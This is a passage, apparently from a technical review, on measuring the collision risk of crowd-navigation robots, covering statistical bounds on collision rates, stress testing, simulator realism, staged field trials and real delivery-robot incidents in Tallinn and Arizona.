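Results for time in personal space depend first on the radius. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues used 0.1 metres, *SONG* (2026) used 0.5 and Wang and colleagues used 1.2. Some researchers instead report a share of time, which can make a robot look safer if it also drives through empty space. Anas, Ong and Malik (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation with Perceived Risk*, noticed this in their own social score, the percentage of steps without an imminent collision. If 20 of 100 steps are risky, the score is 80, but it rises to 96 if the robot then drives another 400 steps through empty space. They suggest counting only the steps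 when somebody is within sensor range.

Wang and colleagues' results from the Arena simulator show several of these problems. Each planner attempted 160 scenarios, and any contact ended the attempt. *HEIGHT* (2024) and AttnGraph are planners from other groups that represent people and the robot as a graph.

| Planner | Success | Hit a person | Hit a wall | Timed out | Time within 1.2 m of someone |
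|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's, trained on replayed people | 81.2% | 13.8% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 10.6 s |
| Wang's, trained on social force people | 58.1% | 39.4% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.4 s |
| HEIGHT | 75.0% | 19.4% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 11.8 s |
| AttnGraph | 35.0% | 11.2% | 34.4% | 19.4% | 10.3 s |

AttnGraph hit the fewest people, but in more than half of the scenarios it hit a wall or ran out of time, and a robot that has crashed into a wall can no longer hit a pedestrian. The planner trained with pedestrians simulated by the social force model spent the least time close to people, probably because many of its attempts ended early in a collision.

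### How many episodes are enough

A test without collisions does not show that the risk is zero. If the true collision rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Episodes without a collision | 95% upper bound on the collision rate |
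|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Anas and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate in every test, with 10 runs in each of four kinds of crowd. The true failure rate in any one of those crowds could still be as high as 26 per cent. Showing that a collision rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a collision, or about 47,000 episodes if one ends in a collision.

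When there are collisions, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. With $\hat p$ for the observed rate and $z=1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

In Pohland and colleagues' experiment with unpredictable pedestrians, SARL collided in 26 of 100 trials and the full new method in 11. The confidence intervals for these rates are 18 to 35 per cent and 6 to 19 per cent, which overlap slightly. However, the interval for the difference between the two rates is 4 to 26 percentage points, so the new method is very probably safer than SARL, though the improvement could be small or large.

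Running both planners in the same scenes makes a difference in their collision rates easier to detect. Suppose both collide in 8 scenes, SARL alone in 18 and the new method alone in 3. Only the 21 scenes with different outcomes help show which planner collides less often. If the planners were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 3 would occur about once in 670 tests. If each planner had been run in a separate set of scenes, a gap at least as wide as the same totals, 26 collisions to 11, would occur by chance about once in 100 tests.

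These formulas assume that episodes are independent, which they often are not. Wang and colleagues tested their final planner on 2,155 clips and give an interval of 91.4 to 93.7 per cent for its success rate. But the clips come from only 19 videos, and a single shopping street in Zurich accounts for 27 of the 159 failures. If outcomes within a video have a correlation of $\rho$ and each video supplies $m$ clips, the effective number of episodes is

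$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With about 113 clips per video, a correlation of 0.02 between outcomes from the same video makes 2,155 episodes about as informative as 660 independent ones and the confidence interval 1.8 times as wide. Wang's simulator, at roughly 1,000 steps a second, could run 30,000 episodes in about an hour, but repeating the same clips would not help much because they cover only a few streets. Results also vary between training runs of the same planner, so evaluating a training method requires testing several trained copies.

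### From test episodes to days of service

An operator needs to know how often the robot will hit someone at a particular site. If each encounter ends in a collision with probability $q$ and the robot has $m$ encounters a day, the average time between collisions is

$$\frac{1}{q\,m}\ \text{days}.$$

A robot that has one collision per 1,000 encounters and 200 encounters a day hits someone every five days on average. A fleet of 100 such robots has 20 collisions a day.

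To convert a collision rate per episode into a rate per encounter, the evaluator must define an encounter and count it the same way in the simulator and on site. The evaluator could use Francis and colleagues' definition of a conflict, a short meeting in which the robot and a person would collide if neither reacted. If a test consisted of 500 episodes without a collision, each containing ten such encounters, the upper bound of 0.6 per cent per episode would become 0.06 per cent per encounter. For a robot that has 200 encounters a day, the test cannot rule out an average of about one collision every eight days.

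Suppose instead that the requirement is at most one collision a year. The robot has 73,000 encounters a year, so showing that it meets this requirement takes about 219,000 encounters without a collision, or nearly 22,000 episodes of the same kind. The logged closing speeds then help show how many of the expected collisions would be harmless bumps.

The unit used to report collisions can change how results compare. Wang and colleagues' replay-trained planner hit pedestrians in 3.7 per cent of episodes in their own simulator and 13.8 per cent in Arena, where it drove more slowly and trips took about 46 seconds instead of 12. Dividing by the average trip time gives roughly 0.3 per cent per second in both. The rate per metre driven was more than twice as high in Arena.

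### Searching for rare failures

Random testing wastes most runs on uneventful episodes. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives the relative error of a collision probability $p$ estimated from $n$ random runs as approximately $1/\sqrt{np}$. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that estimating a probability of 0.001 with a relative error of 1 per cent takes ten million runs.

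Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous situations more common in the test and then correcting for it. The evaluator draws each situation $x_j$ from an altered distribution $g$ instead of the realistic one $f$, and computes

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\text{collision in run } j]\;\frac{f(x_j)}{g(x_j)}.$$

For example, suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 steps out without looking, and the robot hits a fifth of these people and no one else. The true collision probability is 0.0002 per pedestrian. In a test of 1,000 runs, the evaluator makes half of the pedestrians step out without looking, and the robot hits 100 of them. Each collision gets a weight of $0.001/0.5=0.002$, so the estimate is $100\times0.002/1000=0.0002$. The relative error is about 9 per cent, and random testing would need more than half a million runs to match it.

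*Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (2016) shows how quickly adaptive importance sampling can estimate collision risk. For a simulated aircraft with four likely ways of hitting an obstacle, the method estimated a collision probability of 0.4 per cent, with a tight confidence interval, in under two seconds.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the realistic distribution matches the behavior of real pedestrians. If one real pedestrian in 100 steps out without looking, the true risk in the example is ten times the estimate, and nothing in the simulation reveals the error. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) warns that a poor choice of altered distribution can give estimates with high variance. If the altered distribution almost never produces one type of failure, a typical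 test will miss it and the estimate will be too low.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a robot could fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), a simulated car approaches a pedestrian crossing. The car follows a fixed driving rule, while a learning algorithm controls the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. The algorithm's reward rises as the car gets closer to a pedestrian and falls with each improbable choice, so it learns to cause a collision through the most ordinary behaviour possible. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than tree search, and found them more efficiently.

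Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give two reasons for looking for the most likely failure. It uncovers a weakness that developers can fix, and no other failure can be more likely. The second point limits the probability of each single sequence of events, but not the total probability of failure. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a billion, a million variations that are almost as likely have a total probability of nearly one in a thousand. The search may also have missed a more likely failure.

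Evaluators can also use adversarial pedestrians, who try to cause a collision. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021) applies this idea to robots in workplaces. Unless evaluators limit the adversary's speed, acceleration and attention, the test shows only that a person determined to touch the robot can do so.

*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) reports on Surrealist, a search tool that the robotics company ANYbotics tried on two experimental navigation algorithms. Starting from five typical industrial scenes, the tool generated harder versions that cut one algorithm's success rate to 40.3 per cent. Half of the participants found the generated scenes more challenging than their usual manual tests.

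The tool kept changing the scenes to make the algorithm fail, so the 60 per cent failure rate depends on how long and how well the tool searched. The algorithm would not fail that often in a real plant, and a longer search could raise the rate even if the robot stayed the same. To estimate a failure rate in service, the evaluator has to find out how often similar situations occur there and how often the robot fails in them.

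### What published tests measure

Few published comparisons meet these standards. *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from January 2020 to July 2025 that proposed navigation algorithms. Of these, 53 compared their algorithm numerically with somebody else's, 17 gave numbers only for their own and 15 gave no numbers on navigation performance. Only 46 used a social measure, such as distance to people. Of the 69 papers that used any measure, 36 gave no reason for their choice.

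Planners were mostly compared with old methods. The most common were ORCA, the social force model, the dynamic window approach (a classical method that compares short arcs the robot could drive), and learned planners such as CADRL and SARL. The reviewers found only one baseline created since 2020, which they call CrowdNav. Beating these methods is weak evidence that a planner is better than current ones.

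In a review of papers from a single database, IEEE Xplore, 26 papers claimed to outperform their baselines. Of these, 22 based the claim on at most two measures or at most two rival algorithms, and in three the claim did not follow from the evidence. The proportions may differ in other databases. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) similarly argues that researchers choose different measures and can bias a benchmark to support the conclusions they want to present.

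Francis and colleagues, a group of more than thirty researchers, wrote the guidelines that are the closest thing to a common standard. They recommend reporting as many of the usual navigation measures as possible and stating every threshold, such as the radius of personal space. They also recommend showing the spread of results, for example with histograms, because averages hide outliers and consistency is essential for safety. They advise testing in simulation first to weed out bad planners, then surveying people once the robot is reliable.

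The guidelines do not set an acceptable collision rate or a minimum number of episodes, so the evaluator must derive both from the safety requirement. Francis and colleagues also found no convincing way to decide whether one measure is better than another. According to *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025), matching calculated measures to people's judgments remains an open problem.

### Simulators and their realism checks

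Simulators add to the inconsistency because they report different metrics. According to *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), SEAN 2.0 reports collision rate and time spent not moving, SocialGym reports force and blame, and SocNavBench reports path quality and disruption to pedestrians. *Demonstrating Arena 5.0* (2026) describes a photorealistic simulator intended partly to solve this inconsistency, and notes that highly specific settings and simulators often make published results hard to reproduce.

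The simplest tools represent people as circles on a flat floor. In *CrowdSim++*, Rosano, Leocata and colleagues added obstacles, a laser scanner and 120 floor plans of real buildings to the simulator from the SARL experiments. SONG, by contrast, renders realistic images for robots that navigate by camera. Better images help to test whether the robot can detect a person, but they do not make the person walk more realistically.

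Most checks of simulators against reality are demonstrations. *NavIsaacLab* (2026) describes a planner, trained entirely in simulation, that drove a real robot past oncoming pedestrians and through a crowded lobby without any tuning. *Beyond Isolation* compared one navigation model in a real room and in a digital copy, and found similar behaviour by visual inspection. Such checks can reveal gross errors in the simulated robot, but they do not test whether collisions are as frequent in the simulator as among real people. That would require many matched encounters and a comparison of how closely people pass and how often they give way.

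To narrow the gap between simulation and reality, the *HEIGHT* researchers gave the network processed inputs, such as detected positions of people, because these differ less between the two. They also matched the simulated robot's movement to the real one's. They still wanted other improvements, including a more natural model to replace ORCA pedestrians.

### Do simulated rates carry over to people?

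The evidence so far suggests that absolute collision rates in simulation do not reliably predict real-world rates. In the same scenes, the same version of Wang and colleagues' planner collided in 4.4 per cent of episodes when pedestrians replayed recorded movements and in 1.8 per cent when they followed the social force model. The final planner failed once in 20 real trials, but 20 trials are too few to tell which simulation was closer.

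A simulation overstates collision risk when simulated people cannot step aside or when every close pass counts as a collision, and understates it when simulated people always notice the robot. *Crowd against the machine* (2021), which presents a crowd simulator for benchmarking, acknowledges that no simulation can reproduce everything a crowd may do, especially its reactions to a robot. The planner in *Ratatouille* (2025) learned from real people, and the researchers caution that testing it among simulated people may affect its performance unpredictably.

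Even tests with real people can underestimate collision risk if those people are used to the robot. Francis and colleagues describe several cases in which robots had a good record around their developers and then collided with visitors. An investigation suggested that the developers had unconsciously learned to keep out of the way.

An evaluator can still use simulated collision rates by treating the mix of people as unknown. The table does this for two planners from Yao and colleagues, one trained with the robot visible to pedestrians and one with it hidden. The first and last rows give the rates Yao and colleagues measured, and the rows between give averages for different mixes.

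| Trips on which nobody gives way | Trained with visible robot | Trained with hidden robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 10.6% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 49.5% | 2.9% |

The second planner is better in every row, so it is the better choice whatever the mix of trips. But the mix affects the expected number of collisions, which for the first planner rises more than sevenfold if the share of such trips grows from 1 to 20 per cent. The only way to find out which row applies is to observe people around the robot at the actual site.

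## Trials among people and incidents on the street

A developer has to put a robot among people to observe how they behave around it, before knowing how often it will hit them. Running the trial in stages limits the harm. The developer should decide before each stage which results would justify the next one and which would halt the trial.

### From recordings to public space

Testing on recorded sensor data is the safest way to start. A person drives the robot along its future route while the sensors record. The developer then runs the robot's software on the recordings and checks the commands it produces, without the robot carrying them out. The developer can measure how often the software misses people, how long it takes to compute a command and how often the detector raises an alarm on an ordinary day. These tests can't show how people would respond to the planner's driving, because the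 people in the recordings were responding to a human driver.

In staged encounters, informed volunteers approach the robot, cross its path, overtake it and stop without warning. The first encounters take place at low speed. Wang tested a four-legged robot this way. Volunteers know what the robot is and expect it to move, so they probably avoid it better than a distracted visitor would.

In supervised operation, the robot moves among people who never agreed to take part, and a supervisor stays close enough to stop it. The supervisor makes the trial safer but prevents some of the collisions the trial is meant to count. If the supervisor steps in once every 100 encounters and nobody is hit, the robot's own collision rate could be anywhere from about zero to about 1 per cent, depending on how many of those interventions prevented a collision. The developer can narrow this range by simulating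 what would have happened without each intervention.

The table gives one reasonable set of conditions for each stage.

| Stage | Show beforehand | Halt if |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sensor data | Simulated collision rate meets the requirement in unfamiliar crowds | The software misses people within stopping distance or responds too late |
| Staged encounters | Detection works on the recordings, and the robot brakes for dummies | The robot touches someone while moving, or a volunteer has to jump aside |
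| Supervised operation | Every type of encounter repeated without contact, and a reliable stop control | Anyone is injured, interventions exceed the agreed limit, or people give way less often than assumed |
| Wider use | Enough supervised encounters to support the required collision rate | Someone is seriously injured, or conditions move outside those tested |

A rule for stopping a trial can allow for chance. Suppose the requirement permits one contact per 1,000 encounters. A robot that just meets it has only about a 1 in 900 chance of three or more contacts in its first 200 encounters. Three contacts that early are reason enough to stop, even though the trial is still too short to estimate the rate precisely.

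### What changes on a real robot

Many simulators give the planner everyone's exact position. A real robot has to track people, and its tracker can lose someone or confuse two people who pass close together. If two people are walking in opposite directions, both at 1.2 metres per second, and the tracker swaps them, each track appears to reverse. A tracker that averages velocity over the last half second then briefly reports both people as standing still, and the planner may steer into the space one of them is about to enter.

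The field of view is often narrow too. A robot with a 90-degree forward camera can't see a person one metre to its side unless that person is also at least a metre ahead. The robot in *HiCrowd* detected pedestrians only with a front-facing camera, so it missed anyone beside or behind it.

The same robot took an average of 0.15 seconds to compute a motion command, with a standard deviation of 0.07 seconds. If the robot drives at 1 metre per second and a person walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 36 centimetres during an average computation and by more than half a metre during one that takes 0.22 seconds. The camera and brakes add further delay.

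Some people also test or obstruct robots on purpose. In Los Angeles, passers-by have knocked over delivery robots, according to the news site 404 Media. If a robot always stops for a person in front of it, anyone can hold it up for as long as they stand there. Developers should log such episodes separately so that they don't inflate the timeout rate for ordinary encounters.

### Following a stream of people

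HiCrowd's developers tested it in simulation and then among museum visitors, which makes it a useful example of supervised operation. A network trained with reinforcement learning picks a nearby "follow point" that draws the robot into a suitable stream of pedestrians, and a predictive controller then computes how to drive there. In simulation, the controller issues ten commands for each new follow point.

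During training, the software groups people who are close together and moving alike. For each group $j$, it compares the group's average speed and heading with the robot's and measures the distance $d_j$ to the nearest member in metres. The reward for following is

$$r^{\text{follow}}=\max_j\exp\left[-\left(\frac{\Delta v_j}{0.5}\right)^2-\left(\frac{\Delta\theta_j}{15^\circ}\right)^2-d_j^2\right],$$

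where $\Delta v_j$ is the difference in speed in metres per second and $\Delta\theta_j$ the difference in heading. A group one metre away that moves exactly as the robot does earns it 0.37. A group only half a metre away but heading 30 degrees to one side earns it 0.01, so direction matters far more than closeness.

The robot also earns reward for progress and for reaching its goal, but the reward has no collision penalty. Avoiding people is the controller's job. It assumes that everyone keeps walking at constant velocity, and looks for the commands that minimise

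$$J=\min_{\tau}\|\mathbf p_{t+\tau}-\mathbf f_t\|+\sum_{\tau=0}^{9}0.9^{\tau}\sum_i\exp\left(0.5-d^{\,i}_{t+\tau}\right),$$

where $\mathbf p_{t+\tau}$ is the robot's predicted position, $\mathbf f_t$ the follow point and $d^{\,i}_{t+\tau}$ the predicted distance to person $i$. Someone at the collision distance of half a metre adds 1 to the cost at the current step, and someone at 1.5 metres adds 0.37. The controller trades these costs against getting closer to the follow point. This discourages contact but does not rule it out, unlike a hard constraint.

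The researchers tested HiCrowd on recordings of real pedestrians, averaging 7 people per scene, and in synthetic crowds of two opposing streams, averaging 20 people. In one version of each test, people replayed their paths and ignored the robot; in the other, they followed ORCA and reacted to the robot. Each cell shows the success rate, then the collision rate, over 500 episodes.

| Planner | Recorded scenes, people react | Synthetic, people react | Recorded scenes, replayed | Synthetic, replayed |
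|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 88%, 12% | 99%, 1% |
| Predictive controller alone | 98%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 76%, 9% | 91%, 9% |
| CrowdAttn, a learned graph planner | 100%, 0% | 96%, 0% | 55%, 44% | 85%, 12% |
| ORCA | 77%, 0% | 97%, 0% | 61%, 26% | 75%, 23% |
| SARL | 78%, 0% | 85%, 0% | 24%, 71% | 45%, 50% |

No planner hit pedestrians who reacted to the robot, so only the replayed crowds show differences in safety. Comparing HiCrowd with its own controller running alone isolates the effect of the learned layer. In the replayed crowds, the collision rate was 12 per cent with the layer and 9 per cent without it, a difference that could be chance. Success rose with the layer because timeouts fell from 15 per cent to none, and the average trip shortened from 40.7 seconds to 21.8. The robot also passed closer to people, with the average minimum distance falling from 2.11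 metres to 1.55.

In the synthetic replays, the learned layer cut collisions from 9 to 1 per cent. But those pedestrians walk at constant velocity, as the controller assumes, so the test leaves out most of the difficulty of forecasting. The paper also doesn't mention reserving any recorded scenes for testing, so HiCrowd may have been trained on the same scenes it was tested on. The researchers put CrowdAttn at a disadvantage too, by using it without retraining and converting its commands for a robot that can't move sideways.

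### The museum and the Expo

The researchers then tested HiCrowd at a science museum during a holiday, without retraining it. In 20 trials, the robot repeatedly crossed a wide area with few fixed obstacles, moving with, against and across streams of visitors. It often had to steer around 10 people. The researchers report no significant problems such as collisions or freezing, though 20 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent. The paper's only on-site measurements are computing times, so it gives no distances to visitors or visitor ratings. It also gives no separate figures for the system's run at Expo 2025 Osaka.

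The visitors did not know about the experiment, so a supervisor walked with the robot and held a handle with a touch sensor. The robot drove itself only while someone held the handle. The researchers note that the experiments would not have been permitted without this feature. A laser scanner also guarded against collisions, and the robot turned at no more than 45 degrees per second, a quarter of the rate allowed in simulation.

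These precautions were sensible, but they make the result harder to apply to an unaccompanied robot. Visitors saw a person walking with the robot and may have made room for the person. Before removing the supervisor, a developer could have them follow at a distance with a remote stop button and check whether visitors still give way as often.

### Measuring comfort in person

Nobody at the museum rated the robot, but Jafari and colleagues collected ratings in their experiments on comfort. They compared two automatic planners with two remote-controlled conditions. Neither planner was learned. Both steer the robot with social forces, adapted to wheels that can't move sideways, and one also uses projected time to collision. This is the distance to a person divided by the speed at which robot and person are closing along the line between them:

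$$t_c=\frac{\|\mathbf d\|}{v_{\text{closing}}}.$$

Suppose someone is 4 metres away, moving at 2 metres per second relative to the robot and at 60 degrees to the line between them. The person and the robot would pass about 3.5 metres apart, so the ordinary time to collision is infinite. But the closing speed is 1 metre per second, so the projected time to collision is 4 seconds. Earlier work found that the projected time correlates with people's discomfort around electric scooters.

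Walkers rated their overall comfort, the smoothness of the robot's movement, its distance and its speed. They found the planner with projected time to collision more comfortable to walk near than the plain social force planner, but it was slower. Both scored below remote control, and the ratings suggest that this was because they moved less smoothly. A developer could therefore use a remote-controlled run as the standard for comfort in staged encounters, and check for jerky steering before increasing the robot's distance from people.

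Jafari and colleagues also proved that the interaction is stable, meaning that quantities such as the robot's speed stay within bounds. The proof assumes a limit on how strongly pedestrians can disturb the system. It does not rule out collisions, since a robot can bump into somebody while its speed is within those bounds.

### The bus collision in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. The municipal transport company, Tallinn Transport, said up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). A camera on the bus recorded the impact, which pushed the robot across the road. Kaper (2026), in *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, reports that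 the robot belonged to the delivery company Bolt and that Starship Technologies developed it.

The companies disagree about what the robot did after the accident. Tallinn Transport says it drove away, and that leaving without meeting the legal duties of a participant in an accident may be an offence. Starship says its telemetry shows that the robot waited at the roadside for several minutes, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. In IT之家's Chinese report *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, says the robot stayed at the scene for about ten minutes, then contacted a support team and was moved off the road. A board member of Tallinn Transport said it was up to the police to establish the facts.

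Starship blames a misread traffic signal, which it attributes to the evening light, an illuminated advertisement behind the signal, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position. Aaviksoo also said that a light sensor had not worked properly. According to The Machine Record, the company kept its robots away from the junction during its investigation. It also announced software changes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies* page.

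According to this account, the failure involved traffic signals. Crowd avoidance played no known part, and remote staff became involved only after the collision. It is unclear from the account whether the robot used reinforcement learning. The injured people were inside a bus, so even a perfect record with pedestrians would not have predicted the accident. A robot that crosses roads needs separate tests of signal recognition, including at night and in front of illuminated advertisements.

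Another crash in Tallinn, involving a remotely driven taxi, shows why investigators also need to know who was in control. Police said the remote operator had stopped at a red light and then driven on through the intersection. IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* reports that the taxi company attributed the crash to human error and said the vehicle's systems had worked normally. Estonian law treats such an operator as the driver.

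### The Arizona lawsuit

In July, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reported a lawsuit by a 73-year-old pedestrian in Arizona. She alleges that a Starship robot pushed her to the ground and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up, according to *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026). If the allegations are true, the robot failed both to avoid a person and to stop after touching her. The allegations do not establish whether software or a remote operator was driving, or what kind of planner the robot used.

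The events alleged in the lawsuit resemble an incident at Arizona State University in September 2023, and may be the same incident. A university employee told police that she had waited for a Starship robot to pass and then walked behind it. She said it reversed, knocked her down, tried to leave and then tried to back into her again. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* made public the police report, which describes her injuries. According to the AI Incident Database, she had a four-inch cut on her arm and trouble walking.

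Her account points to a gap in the usual simulations. Planners such as the one by Malmir and colleagues never reverse, so testing them can't show what happens when a robot backs towards somebody. A robot that does reverse needs rear sensors and a rule for what to do after contact, such as staying still until a person has checked the scene. If it simply resumes its route, it may drive into someone on the ground.

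### Why incident counts give no rate

The AI Incident Database lists five incidents under Starship's name. Besides the collisions in Tallinn and at the university, a robot scuffed a car's bumper in Texas, another got stuck and fell off stairs on a Los Angeles campus, and a freight train ran over one in Oregon. IT之家 reports that Starship's website claims more than ten million deliveries and 99 per cent autonomous movement. The resulting ratio of one listed incident per two million deliveries is almost useless as a measure of risk.

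If $\lambda$ is the true number of incidents per delivery, $E$ the number of deliveries and $r$ the share of incidents that become public, the expected number of public incidents is

$$\mathbb E[K]=\lambda E r.$$

The count and the delivery total determine only the product $\lambda r$, which is the incident rate multiplied by the share of incidents that become public. If every incident becomes public, the rate is one per two million deliveries. If only one in a hundred does, the rate is one per 20,000. The five incidents also differ in kind, and only the one at the university was a collision with a pedestrian.

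Not every incident becomes public. In April 2020 a delivery robot hit the wheel of a turning bus in Tallinn without injuring anyone, according to Daily Baltic, but the database's Starship list does not include it. Attention also depends on whether someone films the incident. Robots from two other companies, Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics, hit bus shelters in Chicago two days apart in March 2026, and videos of the crashes went viral, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. A robot that bumps into someone's leg on an empty path may leave no public record.

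Mandatory reports could correct the count of incidents, but existing duties fit sidewalk robots poorly. Estonian law imposes duties on participants in a traffic accident, which helps police investigate a single crash but doesn't produce a record of distance travelled. In 2021 the US road-safety regulator ordered companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving, but the order concerns motor vehicles and would not normally cover a bump between a sidewalk robot and a pedestrian. The Machine Record's entry on the Tallinn collision is based on press reports and links to no regulator or court documents.

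Even a complete count of incidents would have to be divided by a suitable measure of exposure. The number of deliveries is a poor measure because a delivery may be a 200-metre trip across an empty campus or a kilometre through a shopping street, so an operator could lower its rate by taking on short, quiet trips. Distance is better, and the number of encounters with pedestrians is better still because it can be compared with test results. Calculating a rate would require operators to publish these totals for each type of site, along with every contact, however minor, any resulting injury, and whether software or a remote driver was in control.
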